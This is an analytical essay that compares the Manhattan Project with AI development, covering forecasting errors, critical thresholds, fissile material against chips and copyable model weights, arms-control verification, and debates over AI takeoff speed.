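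Fermi still doubted that a chain reaction in uranium would work. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, put the chance at ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi's estimate is weak evidence of bad judgement, because things with a ten percent chance sometimes happen. It also became outdated within weeks, when experiments showed that fission releases extra neutrons. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first nuclear reactor.

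Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, and Fermi at first did not. According to Szilard, both were trying to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, including at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. People who build AI tend to think the conservative assumption is that progress won't be faster than expected, whereas people who study its dangers tend to think it is that progress will be.

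### Why there may be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky made Fermi's doubt well known among people worried about AI. In a 2017 essay, he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Smoke under the door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but the alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. Yudkowsky expected the signs of approaching AGI to remain open to dispute, as smoke is, so anyone who waited for agreement before acting would act too late.

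Yudkowsky cited Fermi's doubts and those of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. Yudkowsky argued that experts who say "fifty years" often mean that they don't see how to do it, and that this can feel the same two years beforehand as it does fifty. He added that a technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it. A physicist outside Fermi's project might still have thought a reactor was decades away while one was running in Chicago.

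Most people did learn from the news of Hiroshima that atomic bombs existed, but the bomb was less of a surprise than the headlines of 1945 suggest. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Death dust, 1941* that people were discussing chain reactions publicly within months of the discovery of fission, and that by the early 1940s atomic bombs were a staple of science journalism and science fiction. Secrecy mainly hid how far the project had got, which supports Yudkowsky's point about outsiders.

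These stories can't establish how often experts are wrong, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which they were. He accepts that some people who said powered flight was decades away were right. To find out how reliable an expert's "fifty years" is, someone would have to collect many such forecasts and count how often the technology arrived early, late or not at all. The stories do support Ord's more modest conclusion that a confident dismissal by a prominent expert is much weaker evidence than it seems.

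Szilard is often cited as proof that someone can foresee a dangerous technology and make it safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked Grace to check this claim, and its *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions. Szilard was right that nuclear chain reactions could happen, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that it might affect the war with Germany. His patent didn't keep the idea secret or interest the military. He later persuaded several physicists to withhold their results, which probably slowed the German project, but Joliot-Curie published a measurement of the neutrons released in fission, and several governments then started weapons programmes. Szilard and Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee doesn't appear to be why the American project later sped up.

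Wellerstein thinks Szilard's five years of preparation helped him recognise at once why fission mattered. But his rivals reached the same idea within about a week, so the preparation gained him very little time on the central scientific point. It was more useful in preparing him to argue for secrecy, which few other physicists had considered.

### An argument before anyone knew of fission

Knowing that the bomb worked makes it hard to judge what anyone should have believed beforehand. A dialogue on the online forum LessWrong tries to get around this by imagining two late nineteenth-century researchers, neither of whom has heard of fission, debating the risk from "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". The Catastrophist thinks people may discover a source of explosive power quite unlike gunpowder or dynamite, and points to the Sun as a sign that one exists. The Gradualist explains why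 the Sun only looks like a new kind of thing, and sees no direct evidence that explosives are about to become suddenly and dramatically more powerful.

The Sun stands for human intelligence, and ordinary explosives for existing AI methods. In both cases people can see something far more powerful than anything they have built, but have no clear theory of how it works. The Gradualist's explanation of the Sun corresponds to the AI researcher Richard Ngo's explanation of why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees.

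The Catastrophist could have made quite a strong case with the physics of the day. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts for each kilogram of its mass. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 30 million joules, so a Sun made of coal would last

30,000,000 ÷ 0.0002 = 1.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 5,000 years

Physicists had a better explanation, in which the Sun was slowly shrinking and turning gravitational energy into heat. That could keep it shining for tens of millions of years, but many geologists thought the Earth was much older. Lord Kelvin, who defended this explanation, allowed for undiscovered sources of energy.

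The Sun was much weaker evidence for a bomb, though. One commenter on the dialogue objected that the Sun releases its energy very slowly for its size, so it doesn't show that anyone could release so much energy in a burst. A human body produces several thousand times more heat per kilogram than the Sun does. The Catastrophist would have been right that an enormous store of energy existed, but the Sun was not evidence of the chain reaction that let people release it in a moment. The Sun's energy comes from the fusion of light nuclei, not from fission. Human brains are similar evidence about AI. They prove that general intelligence is physically possible, but not whether engineers will reach it in one large advance or many small ones.

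Another reader complained that the author had picked an example that came true. The reader said a nineteenth-century Catastrophist could have used much the same argument to predict that everyone would soon own a jetpack or that people would routinely travel to Mars. The reply was that readers should forget what happened in 1945 and ask which researcher had the better argument given what was known then.

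That reading of the dialogue is right, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. The author knew which clue would matter and could give it to the Catastrophist, whereas a real researcher in 1890 would have had to pick the Sun out of many curiosities, most of which led nowhere. A better test would use a range of predictions from the period, including the failures. The dialogue does show that the Gradualist could reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong, because that evidence did not yet include the fact that mattered.

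### What physicists could calculate

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak contrasts how hard the bomb was to build with how easy it was to predict. He points out that several physicists worked out the critical mass and likely power of a bomb with pen and paper. The American government approved the project based largely on such calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction.

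Early estimates of the critical mass varied enormously. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated "a pound or two" for nearly pure uranium-235. Theory could give the answer only once someone considered the right material. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee produced a fuller set of estimates, which Ord compares with what happened. Wellerstein gives a later forecast by Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who pushed the American project into production.

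| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive force of a uranium bomb (MAUD, 1941) | 3,600 tons of TNT | 13,000 to 15,000 tons | About 4 times too low |
| Cost of the uranium plants (MAUD, 1941) | $20 million | At least $870 million | Over 40 times too low |
| Running cost per uranium bomb (MAUD, 1941) | $1.4 million | About $97 million | About 70 times too low |
| Cost of the whole project (Bush, 1942) | $400 million | $2 billion | 5 times too low |
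| Start of bomb production (Bush, 1942) | Around the start of 1945 | July 1945 | About six months late |

The physicists forecast the physics much better than the engineering. Even with an excellent theory of fission, they did badly at forecasting the cost of industrial plants that nobody had ever built. Bush's date was good, but Wellerstein calls that something of a coincidence because the project did not go as Bush had planned. The trouble with forecasting engineering matters for the comparison because AI progress also depends heavily on engineering, such as finding better training methods and building larger data centres.

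But theory allowed physicists to find the threshold before they reached it. As the previous section explained, a pile with k below one multiplies stray neutrons by 1 ÷ (1 − k). The inverse of this multiplication is 1 − k, which falls to zero at criticality. Suppose a pile multiplies neutrons 2.5 times when it has 30 layers and 5 times when it has 40. The inverse has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, so if k keeps rising evenly, the pile will become critical at 50 layers. Someone who looked only at the neutron counts would see them double over ten layers and have no reason to expect a threshold at the fiftieth. Fermi's team plotted a similar inverse as the Chicago pile grew, so they knew roughly how large it had to be to become critical.

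AI has nothing like this. Scaling laws predict a model's loss quite well, but nobody has a formula that predicts the model's abilities from its loss, let alone a quantity that would reach zero at the start of an intelligence explosion. Barak thinks researchers can forecast near-term results on particular tests fairly reliably, but not later results or what those results will mean outside the test.

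### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists also used theory to rule out a disaster. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which might release enough heat to fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

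The burning would spread only if new reactions heated the air faster than it lost heat. Otherwise it would die out, much as a chain reaction does in a pile with k below one. The team immediately did further calculations and concluded that the burning could not sustain itself. Self-sustaining burning had seemed possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had not given him a final answer on whether a fission reaction could be controlled with certainty or might continue spreading.

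Ord credits the American team with taking the danger seriously, but thinks the checks were inadequate. Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the work, and another could have made the strongest case for stopping.

The 1954 test of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, supports his caution. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but it exploded with about 15 because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute nothing. The test exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk on the dangers of superintelligence, opens with this example. Ord points out that the bomb's designers had more time and knew more about the relevant reactions than Teller's group had in 1942.

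A calculation is only as reliable as the people who made it. Suppose physicists calculate that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that they made a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

or ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of error, so beyond a certain point it is more useful to check the reasoning than to refine the answer.

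### Two conclusions from the same ignorance

Yudkowsky and Soares think the Chicago experiment turned out well because Fermi understood it. The pile had few visible safety measures, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that inspectors and rulebooks would hardly have helped if nobody had known what was happening inside it. The supplement accepts that even Fermi was taking a risk. If some unknown effect had raised k as the reaction grew stronger, part of Chicago might have become uninhabitable. An unexpected reaction later made the Castle Bravo bomb test more powerful than predicted.

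In an imaginary version of the story, nobody understands the bricks, and a sceptic says there is no need to stop because scientists can't agree on where the danger begins. The supplement argues that this disagreement should make people more worried, because it means the scientists don't know what they are doing. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is in this position, and that researchers understand it far less well than Fermi understood fission. Developers could therefore cross a threshold without knowing it was there.

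Sceptics can start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion. Physicists took the critical mass seriously because they could measure neutrons and calculate what would happen as a pile grew. Nobody has measured anything comparable in AI, so there is no particular reason to believe it has a threshold at all, since a vague resemblance between software and uranium is not evidence of one.

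Each conclusion needs an additional premise, which for Yudkowsky and Soares is that a dangerous threshold probably exists. If a threshold were certain to lie within the next ten doublings of computing power, and equally likely to be at any of them, the next doubling would carry a 10% risk. If there were only a 10% chance that such a threshold existed, the risk would be 1%. Uncertainty about the threshold's location spreads the risk over many doublings, but it can't create risk if there is no threshold. The imaginary scientists have good reason to suspect a threshold because the bricks get much hotter when people bring them together. The corresponding evidence in AI is that AI systems already speed up AI research, but this feedback could remain too weak to sustain itself.

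The sceptics have to assume that a threshold would have left some sign by now. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that one exists. Finding no sign of it lowers that chance to about 1% if researchers would have detected it nine times out of ten, but only to about 9% if they would have detected it one time in ten. In 1890 nobody had found any sign of a nuclear chain reaction, but this was almost no evidence against the possibility of one, because nobody could have looked for it. AI researchers can at least measure how much their systems contribute to research, so the absence of a sign is some evidence against a threshold, though probably not much while the measurements are so crude.

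I find it hard to see how either side could win this argument without better measurements.

Rabi's remark to Fermi still applies, since even a 1% chance would matter if the outcome were bad enough. That is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make a threshold more likely.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Without a theory of capability, people often ask experts what they expect. Barak complains that opinion polls have replaced the kind of principled analysis physicists could do for fission, and that they give a false impression of precision. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives an example, a survey of 352 AI researchers in which some forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave even odds of the first in 121 years and of the second in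 44. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm estimate of either.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take some common sense to interpret. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. The prediction held, but models passed 80% only a few months after the two years ended.

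A more systematic record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In 2025 the institute checked their near-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of AI ability and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that took place, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

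Four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since they all depended on the same advances in language models. The institute also found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on these questions and how much long-term risk they expected from AI. The results are a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow AI progress, but they don't show that the most worried forecasters were right about long-term risk.

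Simple extrapolation has done better on broad measures. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Adding 14 points a year gives about 165 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year includes data from the same period. Extrapolation is also little help in predicting particular skills, such as those tested by the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and the cyber tasks on which models improved unusually fast in 2026.

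Experts can be badly surprised by AI even when its overall progress is smooth. The physicists of 1933 were wrong because nobody had yet discovered fission, whereas the forecasters of 2022 mostly failed to expect a fast trend to continue. The forecasters' surprise is good evidence that AI capabilities can arrive earlier than experts think, but not that they will arrive in a single jump.

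## Scarce fissile material and easily copied software

The worst wartime forecasts about the atomic bomb concerned the cost of its factories, which made up most of the project. According to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), about 80% of the money went to plants that produced fissile material. Only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, although most accounts of the project focus on it. AI also depends on expensive factories and a lot of electricity. But every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a finished AI model is a file that can be copied by anyone who has it. An AI breakthrough could therefore be as expensive to achieve as the bomb but far easier to repeat.

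### What held the bomb back

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. Uranium-235 behaves almost identically to the rest of the uranium in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so reactors have to make it. The Manhattan Project pursued both materials at once, uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the project's spending up to the end of 1945.

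| Part of the project | Cost, millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 20.6% |
| Raw materials, such as uranium and graphite | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |

AI Impacts says that 90% of Manhattan Project spending went to building factories and producing fissile material. Oak Ridge and Hanford account for about 84%. The share reaches 90% only if it includes raw materials and the heavy water plants, which were a precaution in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors.

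Nearly three quarters of the Manhattan Project's total cost seems to have gone to construction and other one-off expenses. According to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the enrichment work at Oak Ridge employed three quarters of the project's workers. Wellerstein cites records that put Oak Ridge's share of US electricity at about 0.9%, and he thinks the popular figure of one seventh is far too high.

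Wellerstein uses the same costs to explain why Germany never came close to a bomb. German physicists were wrong about several things but not far behind in theory. Germany lacked an industrial production programme, which he considers much more important than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

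Fissile material was a tighter limit than physics, but other countries lacked it partly because they didn't know how to produce it in quantity. The American government's official account of the bomb project concentrated on physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it. It left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants, which Wellerstein calls the really hard part.

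Plants on this scale are also hard to hide. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought that after 1945 any country with a hundred good engineers could have built a bomb. In the commenter's view, nonproliferation efforts work because enrichment needs unusual equipment and leaves traces that outsiders can detect in time.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how international inspectors check that countries aren't making nuclear weapons. The older inspection system focused on sites that governments had declared. It repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. Still, every programme that the inspectors missed was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. A stronger system, in which inspectors also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies about undeclared sites, has had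 no known major failures.

### A sudden weapon and a slow arsenal

A single plane destroyed the centre of Hiroshima. The United States *Strategic Bombing Surveys* estimate that doing the same damage with conventional weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers and 1,200 tons. Both estimates assume the average accuracy American bombers achieved in the last three months of the war.

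Atomic bombs enormously increased the damage one plane could do, but at first they added little to the total damage the United States could do. Tonnage totals in United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987) show that B-29s dropped 147,000 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands. By the survey's estimates, the two atomic bombs did as much damage as another 3,300 tons would have, which is about 2% of the B-29 total.

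The arsenal then grew slowly for several years. The table compares official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total force in megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
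|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

In some years one count is more than twice the other, but both have fewer than forty weapons in 1947 and several hundred by 1950.

Little more than a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, when the country had enough fissile material for one or two. By the official figures, the stockpile passed 123 bombs in 1949 and 466 in 1952. There were other shortages besides material. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, and nobody had completely assembled any of them.

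The United States would have needed about 70 bombs as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, or about 120 as destructive as the Nagasaki bomb, to repeat the B-29 campaign against Japan. It had 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Matching all the bombs that Allied planes dropped in the war, about 3.4 million tons, would have taken about 1,600 Hiroshima bombs. The stockpile passed that number in 1954, though by then its weapons were much more powerful. Measured by explosive energy alone, the stockpile passed the Allied total in 1949, when it reached 4.19 megatons, but this measure overstates its power because one large explosion wastes much of its energy on things it has already destroyed.

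Christiano roughly estimated in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. The official figures fit this fairly well. The U.S. stockpile still grew very fast. The number of weapons doubled about every eight months from 1945 to 1950, and *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris 2013) puts the eventual peak at 31,255 in 1967. A graph of total U.S. destructive power would show a steep rise beginning in 1945, but it would not show how much so small an arsenal was worth to the only country that had one.

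### Chips and electricity

The best AI parallel to enrichment is training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), which takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Very few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A single factory for such chips can cost $20 billion or more, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. As with enriching uranium, knowing the physics isn't enough, because much of the difficulty lies in manufacturing methods that a few companies have refined for decades.

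Electricity demand is comparable too. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.2% of US electricity generation. Four or five such sites would use about the same share as the Manhattan Project did.

But a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle than a shortage of uranium. A bomb with only half a critical mass won't explode. Under the scaling law described earlier, a model trained with half as much computation has a loss only about 3.5% higher, although the difference could matter more for some abilities. A developer with half as many chips could also make up the difference by training for twice as long.

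A developer can also reuse all its chips after a training run has produced a new model. A bomb's fissile material can't be used for anything else while the bomb is in storage, and exploding the bomb destroys it.

### The price of one more

The $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent given earlier covers only the making of one more bomb. AI Impacts puts the average for the first nine American bombs, including the cost of the project, at about $111,000 a ton. The lower figure relies on an anecdote. Shortly before takeoff for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. Ord's figure for the running cost of a uranium bomb is nearly four times as high. So even after the government had paid for the plants, each additional bomb cost tens of millions of dollars at 1945 prices.

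Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing. The model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that file in about 27 minutes, and a drive large enough to hold it costs a few hundred dollars at most.

Another commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought the bomb a poor analogy for AI risk because the United States invented it in 1945 but couldn't mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas software is trivial to mass-produce once someone has written the code. A large model's file is indeed easy to copy, but running it takes chips.

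By a rough calculation, a developer that has just trained a model could run tens of thousands of copies of it on the same chips. Training takes about three times as much computation per token of text as generating does. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same chips could in principle generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second, enough for 290,000 copies each producing 20 tokens a second. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number might be several times lower, in the tens of thousands.

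Someone who stole a model's weights would not have the developer's fleet of chips, and with 1% as many chips could run only 1% as many copies. But a thief with a modest number of chips could start using the model that day, whereas a country that stole the complete design of the bomb in 1945 had to build its own plants to make fissile material before it had a weapon.

### How quickly others catch up

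Other developers can also reach the same ability without stealing anything. Epoch AI estimates that openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months on average, or about five points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. The AI estimate is an average across many tests and may understate the lag in practical use if developers of open models concentrate on doing well in tests, but the actual lag would have to be twelve times the estimate to match the Soviet one.

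Part of the reason is that developers keep learning to get the same result with less computation. Epoch estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, which makes an enormous difference over several years. Suppose that training a model with some particular ability takes 100,000 chips today. If the length of training and the type of chip stay the same, the number needed three years later is

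100,000 ÷ 2^(36/h)

where h is the number of months the computation takes to halve.

| Time to halve | Gain in one year | Gain in three years | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 16,800 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 4,400 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147-fold | 680 |

Only governments and large companies could still afford to train such a model at the slow end, but a small company might be able to at the fast end. Faster chips would reduce all three numbers further. But some improvements may work well only in very large training runs, in which case a small developer would gain less than the table suggests.

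Rising efficiency only partly explains a lag of just four months. At the middle rate, the computation needed falls by 29% in that time, so a follower would still need about 70% as much as the leader used. Either the developers of open models have nearly that much computing power, or they have found a shortcut such as training on the answers of the leading models. The leaders can also use better methods to train a stronger model on the same chips. So the computation needed to match last year's ability can fall very quickly without the followers catching up.

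Bomb designers also learned to use less material. Wellerstein recounts that after the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb into several bombs of the newer design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible. But physics limits such savings, since any design needs enough material to sustain a growing chain reaction. If AI has a similar minimum, it may be far below the computation language models use now, since human brains seem to learn with much less.

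### Whether chips are the new uranium

Baker argues carefully for treating chips somewhat like uranium. He considers treaties that would set rules for training AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, such as requiring developers to stop training if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Devices built into the chips could help inspectors check that developers follow the rules. Baker asks whether the obstacles would be worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control.

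One obstacle is that governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Cost is another obstacle, though Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections. Governments would also have few precedents for such a system, but in the nuclear case they built up precedents gradually. International inspectors started with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

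Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments having a limited inspection system that they could expand later. He also thought that countries would probably not accept inspections for AI as costly as those for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority when he was writing in 2023.

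The argument works only while dangerous AI requires a large number of specialised chips. Baker says that a limit based on computation should ideally change as methods improve. In the example above, rules that applied to training runs on 100,000 chips would have to cover runs on 4,400 chips three years later, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall by almost two thirds every year. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than training runs. A network of about 300 sensor stations picks up the sound of nuclear tests and the particles they release into the air, while a training run produces little that outsiders can detect except heat and heavy electricity use. Checks on chips wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of a model on somebody's drive, although they might reveal a large data centre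 running it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much blunter comparison in January 2026, when the United States was about to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* reports that he added "and bragging that Boeing made the casings". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects such comparisons. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia profits from selling chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

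Advanced chips are more like enrichment equipment, which can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs, than like the weapons in Amodei's comparison. A country that buys them gains the capacity to train many models and run many copies of them, which is worth more than any single model. But no sale takes the buyer past a threshold equivalent to a critical mass, and a country without the newest chips can still use more of the older ones. Withholding chips could therefore delay a rival and reduce how much AI it can run, but is unlikely to prevent it from gaining a particular ability for long.

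### How fast a jump would spread

In 1945 nobody had a stockpile of fissile material, so every new bomb had to wait for Oak Ridge and Hanford to produce more. AI companies, by contrast, already have huge numbers of chips, which can run an old model one day and a new one the next. If a developer discovered a method that suddenly made its models far more capable, it could switch all its customers to the new model within days. If it published the weights, or somebody stole them, other companies could start running the model nearly as soon. The total power of AI in use might then jump almost as abruptly as the power of the best model.

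How far this would go depends on how much computation the new ability takes. If the new model needed a hundred times as many tokens for each task, the 290,000 copies in the earlier example would complete only as many tasks as 2,900 copies without the extra tokens. The shortage of computation would also limit how much the model could speed up AI research. Christiano remarks in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that information technology can change much more rapidly than the large-scale manufacturing on which nuclear weapons depended. But chips also come from large-scale manufacturing, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

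A jump in AI capability that came from using existing chips better could spread within weeks, while one that came from using far more computation would spread only as fast as companies could build factories, data centres and power supplies. Reasoning models were a mix of the two, because developers could run them on the chips they already had, but each answer took much more computation than before.

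## A single-purpose weapon and a general-purpose technology

The atomic bomb has one use, while people use AI for thousands of tasks. This affects how suddenly each technology could arrive, because it determines who will pay for the early versions. Chicago Pile-1 produced about half a watt on its first run, too little heat to sell, and a bomb that failed to explode would have had no use. The Manhattan Project therefore had to spend most of its $2 billion before it had a weapon, which only a government at war was likely to do.

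A mediocre AI model can still be worth buying. A program that translates clumsily saves some people time, and their payments help its developer build a better one. Sales also attract competitors, whose models fall between one advance and the next in capability. This is partly why Christiano expects big jumps to become harder as spending grows.

Fission produced a city-destroying weapon less than seven years after its discovery, but its use for electricity grew gradually. The first reactor to supply a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, started up in 1954, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity then took four decades to reach its peak of about 17%. Christiano pointed out that the jump in energy per kilogram mattered far more for bombers than for power stations.

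### Weaker versions and the output test

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* turns this into a general argument. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so it tends to come first. If it is also nearly as useful, somebody will build and use it. So the world should already be changing fast before the most powerful AI exists. In a short post introducing the essay, Christiano wrote that this argument seemed to have a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

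He also applied it to investors. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world. The earlier investor would collect six months of "absurd profits".

Under Christiano's proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would pass, since four years that include a one-year doubling will normally include a doubling overall. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output currently doubles about every 25 years. If output doubles in T years, its average annual growth is 2^(1/T) − 1.

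| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If each doubling of the economy took half as long as the last, the four-year doubling would end two years before the one-year doubling began, and anyone who recognised the four-year doubling at its start would have six years' warning. But a takeoff can give some warning and still count as fast under this test. This would happen if the economy grew by 3% a year for a long time, then by 20% in one year and 100% in the next, although hardly anyone could miss the year of 20% growth.

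Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus largely agreed in 2022, giving a slow takeoff a 69% chance. Their estimate had fallen by about four percentage points after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky.

World output is also an awkward measure. One critic of the test pointed out that if AI makes half of what people buy far cheaper and barely affects the rest, total output depends very little on how much cheaper the first half becomes. Suppose people always buy the two halves in equal amounts, and each costs $1. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the pair costs $1.10 and people can afford 82% more of everything. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, they can afford just under 100% more, and output never quite doubles however far the price falls. Real statistics adjust for changes in what people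 buy, but expensive things that AI can't improve would still hold total output down.

### Precursors that have little effect

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay kept relying on an unsupported intuition that a system with 95% of a technology should have at least 10% of its impact. Besides the Bitcoin example, he asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also noted that there had been no "preatomic bomb". There had been a nearly critical pile, but it had no military or economic effect.

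Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker examples of sudden gains than they seem, because each began as a feeble early version under the same name. Amazon sold about half a million dollars' worth of books in 1995. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, and in May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Both had most of the crucial ideas from the start but took years to have a large effect. If the first powerful AI resembles them, its precursor will be the previous year's version of the same system. The atomic bomb is different because the first two used in war destroyed cities.

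Yudkowsky's better point is that a small improvement in a technology's ability can make a large difference to how people use it. He said that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold was not. Christiano wasn't sure how much AlphaFold 2 was worth. He said he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, but that a return of ten times the cost wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it had worked well. This more exact version of Christiano's claim allows for the many products that become useful only above some level of quality, as long as researchers have to spend roughly in proportion to what the product is worth.

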